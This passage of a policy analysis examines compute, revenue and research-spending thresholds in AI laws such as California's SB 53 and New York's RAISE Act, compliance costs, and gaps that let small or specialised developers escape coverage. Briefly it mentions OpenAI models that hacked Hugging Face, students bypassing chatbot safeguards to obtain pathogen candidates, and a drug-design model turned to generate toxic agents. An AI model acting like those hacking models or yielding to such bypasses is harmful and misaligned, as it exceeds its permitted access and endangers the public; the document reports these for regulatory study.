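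Reinforcement learning raises a different problem. It happens during training, so a law can count it, but an operation used in later training may add much more ability than one used in pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would leave later training out of the count and, if necessary, set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. That would lower a threshold of 10^26 operations to 10^25, the figure Anthropic chose in 2026, although Anthropic does not give this reason.

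Counting the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, can also push a model over the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act counts this computing. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 10^25 operations. A developer then uses the text to help train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model's total is just below the European threshold if the developer counts only its training, but almost twice the threshold if the developer also counts generating the text.

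### Efficient models and the choice of 10^26

Better designs let a model do the same work with less training. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If that saving carried over to the largest models, a model that needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations would need about 2 × 10^25, and SB 53 would no longer cover it.

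More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, so they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly. That would give regulators time to adjust the threshold, though they admit it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Lowering it would keep equally capable models covered, but would also place duties on more start-ups and academics with little money.

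Specialised models are a harder case. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, because of its specific kinds of input and output, even though it took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. American statutes that define a frontier model by a fixed number provide no such power. A lower threshold for biology might help. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this approach, because scaling laws are less well established in biology and many more developers can afford training runs of that size.

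Critics also complain that nothing special happens at 10^26 operations. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn observe that American and European lawmakers chose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten without explaining either choice in detail. The European Commission says only that it does not yet know enough about what models above its threshold can do.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents 10^26 as the point where danger begins, but it matters less when the threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler say regulators cover large models because those models might be dangerous, and should raise the threshold if they turn out to be safe. The company thresholds have no better basis, since nobody has shown that a developer becomes dangerous at $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

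### How quickly a fixed number ages

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimates to have passed that level. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI's 2026 overview lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The true record is probably higher, because at fivefold growth a year the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and many developers do not publish enough for outsiders to work out the total. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* warns that even its "confident" estimates may be wrong by a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of 30.

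Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models at or above the lower threshold of 10^25 operations, plus 22 more that Epoch could not rule out. Only 12 developers made the 33 models, with OpenAI accounting for eight and Google for six. A law that covers developers therefore applies to far fewer companies than there are models. Sacks's prediction that a 10^25 threshold would cover most of Silicon Valley was far from true in 2025, even without a revenue or spending test.

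However, the number of models is likely to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects how much compute the world will use for AI, estimates the share that will go to training released models, and divides that share among large and small models in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. Its median forecasts are below, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
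|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their ranges. This is a weak test, because they built the forecast with data from the same years. Epoch AI used a different method and reached a similar projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. But both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so an error there would affect both.

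Cheaper chips are one reason for the growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. If rental prices follow that trend, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $14 million in 2028, which many more start-ups could afford.

The last row of the table shows a possible solution. If the law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, the number of new models it covered each year would stay roughly constant. The regulator would have a steady workload, and companies would no longer be covered once they fell behind. But a model that was dangerous enough to cover in 2026 would be no safer in 2028 just because someone had trained a larger one. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest model, which its developer might prefer to keep secret.

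### Why recent laws add a company test

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's 2026 framework all combine compute with a measure of the company. California lawmakers passed SB 53 with this combination within months of the working group's advice, even though its company measure, gross revenue, is the kind of generic test the group warned against.

The compute condition removes much of the reason for that warning, because it leaves out large companies that have not trained a large model. Compute is also the earliest sign that a company is about to become a frontier developer. Revenue and research spending are not substitutes for it, because neither shows what a company has trained.

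The company condition mainly addresses the effect of cheaper chips, which let smaller companies reach the compute threshold. Without the condition, any start-up that spent $14 million on a training run in 2028 would have the same duties as OpenAI. The condition lets lawmakers leave the compute threshold unchanged for longer, or even lower it to catch efficient models, without placing the full duties on small companies.

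Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with other measures, either capability tests to catch the most capable models or user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. The American laws add revenue for a different purpose, to reduce the number of developers with full duties. Revenue is some indication of how many people use a company's products, but a small laboratory with an exceptionally dangerous model might have almost no revenue.

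Heim and Koessler's rule is that compute alone should trigger only lighter duties, and that heavier duties should depend on better evidence of risk. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act follow the first part, but they tie the heavier duties to revenue, which is mainly evidence that a company can afford them.

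## How much the rules would burden smaller developers

Lawmakers reserve the heavier duties for companies with enough revenue to afford them. That makes sense only if the duties cost enough to hurt a smaller company, but there is little evidence on what they cost. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. There seems to be no published estimate of what the law costs developers. The existing figures are for other rules, and several come from people arguing for stricter or lighter regulation.

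### One-off and recurring work

Most AI start-ups have no duties under these laws. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, a company that only uses, hosts or builds on another developer's model is not a frontier developer in New York. For companies that train frontier models, the table groups the main duties in California and New York by when they arise.

| When | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
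|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | Set up a public contact address | Write a safety framework covering ten topics; set up an anonymous reporting channel (California); file an ownership statement (New York) |
| With each new or substantially modified model | Publish a seven-item basic report | Summarise risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| On a schedule | Nothing | Review the framework yearly; summarise risks from internal use every three months; renew the ownership statement every two years and pay a fee (New York) |
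| When something happens | Report serious incidents; explain any redactions and keep the full document for five years | Publish and justify material changes to the framework within 30 days |

A small frontier developer therefore doesn't have to file regular reports. It can include the seven items in the system card it may be publishing anyway. In an incident report, the developer only has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved internal use. A lawyer could probably write either document in a few days.

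Noticing an incident is harder than reporting it. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to monitor for stolen weights and loss of control, and to have a way to tell ordinary bugs from reportable incidents within New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. The law doesn't explicitly require small developers to have such a system, but a company without one could easily miss the deadline.

A large developer does the most writing in the first year. After that, its work depends mainly on how many models it releases. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduces a joint letter in which three trade associations called the quarterly summaries unnecessary. They also thought a fine of up to $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

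New York's fee could be one of the larger costs. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts small frontier developers from the fee and charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the state's cost of administering the act, but it doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If administration cost $5 million a year and five companies split that cost equally, each would pay $1 million, and a company with $600 million in revenue would pay as much as Google.

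### What the published estimates cover

The most detailed estimate is for a set of rules that never became law. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, which were the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the non-profit arrived at these costs:

- €644,000 for extra evaluations by the developer's own staff
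- €410,000 for evaluation by outsiders
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

The total compliance cost is about €1.4 million per model, or 0.07 percent of the nearly €2 billion that The Future Society estimated a developer would have to invest to build it. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the total is about €820,000, or 1.34 percent of a €61 million investment.

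Some of The Future Society's assumptions raise these cost estimates. It used San Francisco salaries and assumed that most developers of the largest models would fail their first outside evaluation and pay for a second. But it counted only work beyond the safety testing that leading companies already did, so a start-up without a testing team would pay more than estimated.

The percentages are also low partly because the investment figures include the cost of buying chips. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model with 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. The Future Society's compliance costs for such a model come to about €980,000, which is 0.42 percent of its €234 million investment figure but more than 3 percent of a €30 million training cost. The Future Society used its results to argue for stricter rules, and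 the larger investment figure helped that argument by making the percentages smaller.

The only estimate for New York comes from *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), by Will Rinehart, a critic of the RAISE Act at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He asked leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At 40 hours a week, the first year's work would take one person about six to sixteen months. The June 2025 version he used still required independent audits and banned unreasonably risky releases, so complying with the current act should take less work.

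It is unclear how reliable this method is. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) had already applied it to a federal proposal, for which ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart acknowledged that such estimates are not definitive, and nobody seems to have compared them with the hours a frontier developer actually spent.

The official estimate for that federal proposal is not much better. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed (Federal Register, 2024) that companies planning a training run above 10^26 operations notify it every quarter and answer questions about security and safety tests. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that up to 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and computing clusters. That averages 333 hours each for 15 companies,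 or 1,000 each if there were only five. The department concluded that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, because every company above the thresholds was well resourced.

The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the department that the 5,000-hour estimate was far too low. Rinehart adds that federal paperwork estimates are often poor. A 2018 government review found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), raised the separate concern that reporting could be especially hard for open-source projects, which often lack a conventional owner and may have no one responsible for filing.

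Other cost figures for the EU's AI Act can mislead because they cover AI systems in general. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could make up 17 percent of a system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* cites the German statistical office's estimate of about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. Such a sum could be a large part of the budget for modest hiring software, but it is small next to the cost of a frontier training run. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains no cost estimate and mentions only a "significant investment of time and resources".

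### The same cost for a small and a large developer

Suppose one developer spends $40 million a year and another spends $4 billion. The first could just about afford a training run of 10^26 operations at the $35 million price that Heim and Koessler's trend implies for 2026. The table applies some of the estimates above to both developers. It uses $100.61 for each of Rinehart's hours, the hourly wage for lawyers in a California study he cites, and $1.08 per euro, the rate The Future Society used.

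| Yearly cost | Amount | Share of $40 million | Share of $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAISE Act, later years, lowest estimate | $28,000 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| Original RAISE Act, first year, highest estimate | $283,000 | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| EU draft, documentation and quality management only | $390,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| EU draft, with all evaluations, one model a year | $1.5 million | 3.8% | 0.04% |

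A fixed cost takes a hundred times as large a share of the smaller budget. In practice the gap would be narrower, because a large developer releases more models. If it released five a year and paid the full $1.5 million for each, the total would be about 0.2 percent of its budget, a twentieth of the small developer's share.

A cost of 3.8 percent is unwelcome but would rarely decide whether a company survives. The staff time may matter more. At the highest first-year estimate of 2,810 hours, compliance would take almost a fifth of the working time of the seven-person start-up Appenzeller described, unless it hired someone. This supports his argument that small companies are shorter of staff than of money.

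These figures support having an exemption more than they support setting it at $500 million. If lawmakers wanted to keep compliance below 1 percent of a company's spending, even the $1.5 million estimate would justify exempting only companies that spend less than about $150 million a year. A company with $400 million in revenue would pay less than 0.4 percent of it to comply. On cost alone, the $100 million revenue threshold that Anthropic gave as an example in July 2025 is easier to defend than California's $500 million threshold.

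### Evidence from French labour law

Perault acknowledged the risk that companies would stay small to avoid a threshold. Economists have studied this risk closely in France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees.

In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They added the rules to a standard economic model in which more able managers run larger firms. Some managers who would otherwise employ slightly more than 50 people keep their firms just below the threshold. The economists used the size of this distortion to estimate the cost of the rules, which they concluded was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

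An earlier version of the study by Garicano and colleagues, with data from 2002 to 2007, estimated the loss to the economy at less than 1 percent of GDP if wages can adjust freely and more than 5 percent if they cannot fall. Workers lost the most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained. In the model, small firms gain because the rules reduce demand for workers, which holds down wages, and small firms do not bear the cost of the rules.

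Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied the same threshold and found that the share of innovating firms drops sharply just below 50 employees. This suggests that firms near the threshold avoid innovations that would make them grow past it. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent. About four-fifths of the welfare loss comes from firms innovating less intensively, and the rest from fewer new firms and more activity in small firms.

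The harm was limited to incremental innovation. The economists judged how incremental a patent was by how often later patents cited it and how new its text was. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they suggest that a firm willing to risk the regulatory costs will aim for a breakthrough that takes it well past the threshold. They add in VoxEU's *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* that the usual estimates of regulatory costs are too low because they ignore innovation. The same criticism applies to Rinehart's estimates of hours and The Future Society's estimates of salaries.

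The French results show that companies respond to size thresholds, but the figures don't apply well to AI rules. The cost of the French labour rules keeps rising as a firm hires, while writing a safety framework costs roughly the same for a company with 200 employees as for one with 2,000. The French rules also seem to cost a company near the threshold more than AI transparency rules would. A 2.3 percent tax on a $100 million payroll would be $2.3 million a year, compared with at most $1.5 million per model in the estimates above.

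Growth rates also differ, since an ordinary French firm may stay near 50 employees for years, while the company a16z described reached a $500 million run rate in about 15 months. The French evidence suggests that a threshold has little effect on firms that are aiming for a breakthrough, as a start-up that has raised billions of dollars to train a frontier model already is. The gain for small firms may not carry over to AI either, since a few million dollars in compliance costs would hardly lower the pay of AI researchers.

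### When audits and testing are added

Documentation makes up only about a quarter of The Future Society's $1.5 million estimate, and evaluations make up the rest. The burden of SB 53 falls somewhere between documentation alone and documentation with evaluations, because the law requires a large developer to explain how it assesses risks but doesn't set a standard for the tests.

The Future Society estimated the cost of a strict outside evaluation by assuming 30 days of expert work at $3,000 a day, plus the developer's own staff time and a flat fee. It had to guess at the price because academics and non-profits did most such evaluations at the time and rarely charged a market rate. On its assumptions, outside evaluation of a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $440,000, including a likely second attempt.

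The companies that the FRONTIER Act would require to hire an auditor could afford $440,000. A developer that just reaches the act's large tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would take 0.13 percent of its spending, or 1.3 percent at ten times the price. At that higher price, the share would be 11 percent for the $40 million developer, which is a much stronger argument for an exemption than any estimate of the paperwork burden.

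Anthropic's June 2026 framework would also require a security programme and regular tests of its defences. Neither Rinehart nor The Future Society estimated the cost of anything similar. A serious effort to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights would probably cost far more than preparing the documents, and a small company would need much of the same protection as a large one.

Delays could cost even more. Developer B from the earlier comparison has no revenue and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI. If mandatory testing delayed its first product by a month, the company would spend another $125 million before it could start selling, about 80 times the highest compliance estimate. Some of that money would pay for useful research, but a company already selling products could bear the delay more easily than Developer B.

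Rinehart also thinks some of the heavier duties overlap. He asks why New York's original bill required a developer to pass an audit and then separately show that releasing its model was reasonable, since a good audit should have caught any unreasonable risk. But an audit of whether a developer followed its own safety plan can't catch a risk the plan doesn't cover.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

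David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture depends on these costs, and so does Amodei's claim that Anthropic's proposals slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Kahn reports that Amodei made this claim in an August 2026 post, where he also wrote that whether regulation favours large companies depends on its content. Sacks then objected that a federal AI agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval.

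Some of what Anthropic has written fits Sacks's account. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the California committee reproduced, Anthropic repeated that many frontier companies already follow these practices. That makes complying cheaper for them than for a new competitor. Anthropic also argued that without the law, companies might cut back on safety to compete. That is a good public-interest reason for the law, but the law also protects companies that have already paid for safety work.

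Sacks would be right about the effect only if the rules covered the companies that could challenge Anthropic and cost them enough to matter. Disclosure rules with a high threshold don't meet both conditions. The smallest challengers are exempt from the full duties, and even $1.5 million a year would be only about 0.3 percent of revenue for a company making slightly more than $500 million. The cost of training models is a far bigger obstacle. Amodei himself says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing.

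The debate over SB 53 also fits poorly with the idea that the exemption protects large companies. The three trade associations, which represent large technology companies among others, objected to the exemption and wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk, regardless of the developer's size. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would want the same change, but Anthropic supported the exemption. The associations may have objected only because they were looking for weaknesses in a bill they disliked.

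Amodei is right only if the exempt companies are real competitors and the rules slow down the companies they cover. Disclosure slows hardly anyone, so being exempt from it is only a small advantage. Mandatory testing before release could slow the leaders considerably and give exempt companies time to catch up. But it would also strengthen Sacks's case. Anthropic's 2026 threshold test covers Developer B on research spending alone, so B would face the same wait as Anthropic without having Anthropic's income.

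Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He accepts that restaurant chains probably find it easier than small restaurants to follow food safety rules, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This comparison is reassuring about regulation in general, but less so about frontier AI, which has so few competitors that losing even two would matter.

An exemption is worth less to a start-up that expects to outgrow it. A start-up releasing one model a year would save at most about $4.5 million over three years below the threshold. That is little for a company raising billions, though the time saved could still matter to a small team. Investors who expect the company to become large will also consider the cost of complying later. If the rules require only disclosure, that cost is so small for a company with $500 million in revenue that it should rarely deter them. But if companies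 above the threshold had to wait for permission to release each new model, investors would have to account for that delay from the beginning, and the exemption would do much less to help a new company compete with the largest ones.

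## Whether exempt developers can build dangerous models

A high threshold does little harm if the companies below it can't build dangerous models. Anthropic made this assumption in July 2025, when it asked lawmakers to exempt "small developers with models at low risk" of causing a catastrophe. It used nearly the same words that December in its proposal for a federal law.

The assumption that exempt developers cannot build dangerous models could be wrong in two ways. A company with no revenue might raise enough money to train one of the most powerful models in the world, or a company with little money might build a dangerous model. A research spending test would cover the first company but not the second, so the two problems need different remedies.

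### Newsom's veto and the trade associations' letters

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models". He wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". His message gives no example of such a model. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, including whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

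Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that a government has to regulate how companies develop AI because it cannot enforce limits on use against every user, let alone against the AI systems themselves. Newsom may still be right about small models, but if a law misses some dangerous models, the obvious response is to extend it. The gap would justify having no law only if a partial law made people careless, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

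Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. His objection to SB 1047 applies at least as strongly to SB 53. Perhaps he worried less about false security because SB 53 mostly requires documents and so offers less assurance of safety. He had also asked for a law based on evidence, and by then his working group had published its report.

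The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations repeated Newsom's argument in two letters about SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the July hearing, reproduces the first, in which they quoted the veto message and asked for a bill that would "focus on model risk, not developer size". They also thought compute was a poor measure, and wrote that equating a model's size with its risk made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow".

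The associations noticed that the July bill let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer but not extend it to dangerous small ones. They wanted the law to respond to "all relevant scientific evidence, not some of it", but opposed giving the Attorney General "unfettered" authority over who was covered. They suggested, as one alternative, writing the law so that it could use national or international capability tests once these existed.

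The second letter is in the September version of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In it, the associations repeat that "small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models" and cite DeepSeek. They said the amended bill covered models above 10^26 operations only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. This was wrong, because the same amendments had given smaller frontier developers the lighter duties. But those duties don't include assessing risk, so the associations' main complaint still holds.

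### Laboratories with billions of dollars and little to sell

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ball used as his example in 2025, is the closest real company to the hypothetical Developer B. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that two years later SSI had no product or revenue and was valued at $32 billion. In July 2026, SSI announced that a "substantial" investment from Nvidia would let it increase its computing tenfold within 12 months.

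Nvidia and SSI did not disclose the size of their deal. A report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), cites Bloomberg and the Financial Times for a figure of $5 billion, and the data company PitchBook for the $7 billion that SSI had raised before the deal. The report also found only 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer. A small staff is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory can afford.

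Nobody outside SSI seems to know how much it spends, but a spending test would probably cover it soon if it doesn't already. It would pass the threshold in Ball's draft statute, $1 billion over 36 months, after spending a seventh of the earlier $7 billion. If it spread Nvidia's reported $5 billion over three years, it could spend about $1.7 billion a year from that money alone, well above the Carnegie threshold.

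SSI's training compute is also unknown. It can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, which would cost $35 million, or half a percent of $7 billion. Once SSI begins such a run, it has only the light duties under SB 53, because it has no revenue. Nvidia's revenue would count towards SSI's total only if Nvidia controlled the company, and $5 billion at a $32 billion valuation buys roughly 15 percent.

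A compute test might also miss SSI if Sutskever finds a way of learning that needs much less computing, because SSI could then build a very capable system with fewer than 10^26 operations. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, reports that he sees diminishing returns from current methods and wants one closer to how the human brain learns. SSI plans to use ten times as much computing, which suggests that it doesn't expect to need less, but a law shouldn't depend on that.

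None of this proves that SSI's models are dangerous, but the public has no way to tell. 余 also reports that Nvidia saw the company's confidential research before investing, whereas California receives regular summaries of risks from internal models only from large developers. Anthropic's 2026 framework would address this better, because SSI could be covered based on its research spending once it trained a model above 10^25 operations. Andreessen Horowitz, whose staff argued for revenue thresholds, took part in SSI's first $1 billion funding round, so it has a direct interest in the kind of test that exempts the company.

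In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might soon show its first product. Even if sales began immediately, SSI would not face full duties in California until the January after a calendar year in which its sales passed $500 million.

Thinking Machines Lab has also raised billions of dollars, and 余 describes a similar deal in which Nvidia supplied both money and computing. Its revenue, research spending and training compute are all unknown, so it is harder to tell which of the tests, if any, would cover it.

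### Cheap, modified and specialised models

DeepSeek, the trade associations' own example, shows a gap that has little to do with company size. It published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a month before Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 operations. R1 therefore fell below SB 53's compute threshold, and the law would not have covered it whatever DeepSeek's revenue.

In its September analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists R1 among "modern frontier models", alongside OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, R1 does not meet the bill's definition of a frontier model.

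DeepSeek's revenue and research budget are unknown. Appenzeller and Perault guessed that all of its related research, together with Meta's, had cost close to $1 billion, so a research-spending threshold of $1 billion a year would probably also have missed DeepSeek. Even if the law covered DeepSeek, California could demand a safety framework but would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company, and anyone who had downloaded the model's published weights could keep using them.

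Distillation lowers the cost much further. DeepSeek's final run to train a version of Llama on R1's worked answers cost perhaps $1,000. If Meta trained the original 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the total would be below 10^25 even under a law that counted Meta's computing. A start-up that did the same would fall outside every revenue, spending and compute test in the current American laws and proposals.

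A small company could also modify a model that does exceed 10^26 operations. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model to improve its hacking would have no duties under the law. The trade associations rightly pointed out that such changes can add risk, but they also wanted the law to say that the original developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. With that amendment, neither company would have had to report on the modified model.

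The best evidence for Newsom's claim about specialised models is a 2022 chemistry experiment described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Researchers took an AI system for designing drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. Someone would still have to make and deliver a chemical to use it as a weapon. SB 53 would not cover such a system, no matter who built it, because a frontier model must be trained on broad data and designed for general output.

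The table shows how three of the tests apply to these cases. It assumes that each developer offers its models in California.

| Developer | Revenue | Research spending | Training compute | SB 53 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | None as of July 2026 | Unknown; $7 billion raised before Nvidia's investment | Unknown | Light duties if above 10^26 | Covered if above 10^25 and $1 billion a year | Covered if it spends or plans to spend over $1 billion a year |
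| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Unknown; billions raised | Unknown | Depends on compute and revenue | Depends on compute, and on revenue or spending | Depends on spending |
| DeepSeek, when it released R1 | Unknown | Unknown; probably below $1 billion a year | Below 10^26 | Exempt | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| Start-up that repeats the Llama distillation | Little or none | About $1,000 for the final run | About 6 × 10^24, including Meta's | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

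### How quickly others catch up

These gaps would matter less if smaller developers stayed many years behind, but the recent history of reasoning models suggests that the delay can be short. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had reproduced the approach by January 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's own smaller model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out.

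Developers can also run small models in groups. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a system with hundreds of them running in parallel is safer than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

These comparisons measure mathematics and coding. Coding ability matters for cyberattacks, so the comparisons give some indication of how fast hacking skills could spread. They are a weaker guide to biology, where a model needs specialised knowledge and a user needs laboratory skills.

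A legislature also needs much longer than four months to respond. By the time a new threshold took effect, smaller developers might already have built models more capable than the ones that prompted it.

Cheaper computing and better methods together can quickly cut the cost of training a model with a given ability. Suppose that training took 10^26 operations in 2024, at Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million, and assume for illustration that better methods halve the operations needed every year. By 2028 it would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. If the computing a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI found, the training run would cost about $900,000. If methods improved only half as fast, it would cost about $3.5 million, which an ordinary start-up could still afford.

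Some claimed efficiency gains are much larger. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who compared the gain from letting a model reason before it answers to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Brown was describing his own company's method, and such a gain surely doesn't apply to every task. But if the gain on some dangerous task were only 1,000-fold, a model trained with 10^23 operations could match one trained with 10^26. Its user would have to pay for more computing per question, so the saving in training would matter most to someone who needed only a few good answers.

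A dangerous ability also remains dangerous after frontier models surpass it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at MIT, published in 2023, in which students used chatbots to test whether untrained people could get help with pandemic pathogens. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the safeguards and obtained four candidate pathogens and advice on how to proceed. Small developers can now build much better models than those chatbots used. The exercise is weak evidence of danger, though, because the committee mentions no comparison group using only a search engine, and California's working group wanted lawmakers to focus on what AI adds to existing risks.

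### Why large developers still matter most

Anthropic's assumption is more plausible as a claim about which companies encounter new dangers first. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites two warnings from 2025, both from large companies. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and thought versions released within months might make major attacks ten times cheaper. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

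The models that hacked Hugging Face a year later also belonged to OpenAI, and 余 reports that one of them was an unreleased model more powerful than its GPT-5.6 Sol. SB 53 requires large developers to provide summaries of risk from this kind of internal model.

Disclosures by the largest developers can therefore warn the public about abilities that smaller ones will have later. If the delay is four months, a government that reads the reports promptly has four months to prepare. This is a good reason to put the heaviest duties on the largest companies first. The reasoning holds only if those companies have the most capable models, which is why exempting SSI leaves a more serious gap than exempting a start-up that copies last year's models.

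OpenAI's biological warning also complicates the argument, because it appeared in a document covering both o3 and the small o4-mini, which Epoch AI estimates probably took less than 10^25 operations to train. If the warning applied to both models, an efficient model was already close to a dangerous level in early 2025, and the public heard about it only because its developer was large and in the habit of publishing such warnings.

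SB 53 still imposes lighter duties on some exempt developers, but they face no fines, so a developer that hid an incident would risk little. The FRONTIER Act would add penalties. SB 53 also encourages reports about models below the compute threshold and lets members of the public report incidents, though officials need not review the public's reports. Neither law's lighter duties apply to developers of efficient models like R1.

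### If dangerous abilities become widespread

Ball and Ramakrishnan, the main advocates of company-based rules, concede that regulating large companies "may not be an adequate approach" if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a separate company-based rule might cover companies behind the frontier if only a few of them were building models with a particular dangerous capability, such as helping with biological weapons. They doubt that the number would stay small for long. They also say that strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the remaining risks from less advanced models.

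They most firmly support a large investment in using frontier models to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic reached a similar view, and half of its 2026 framework concerns preparation for biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates", including disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. Anthropic warns that these take years to build.

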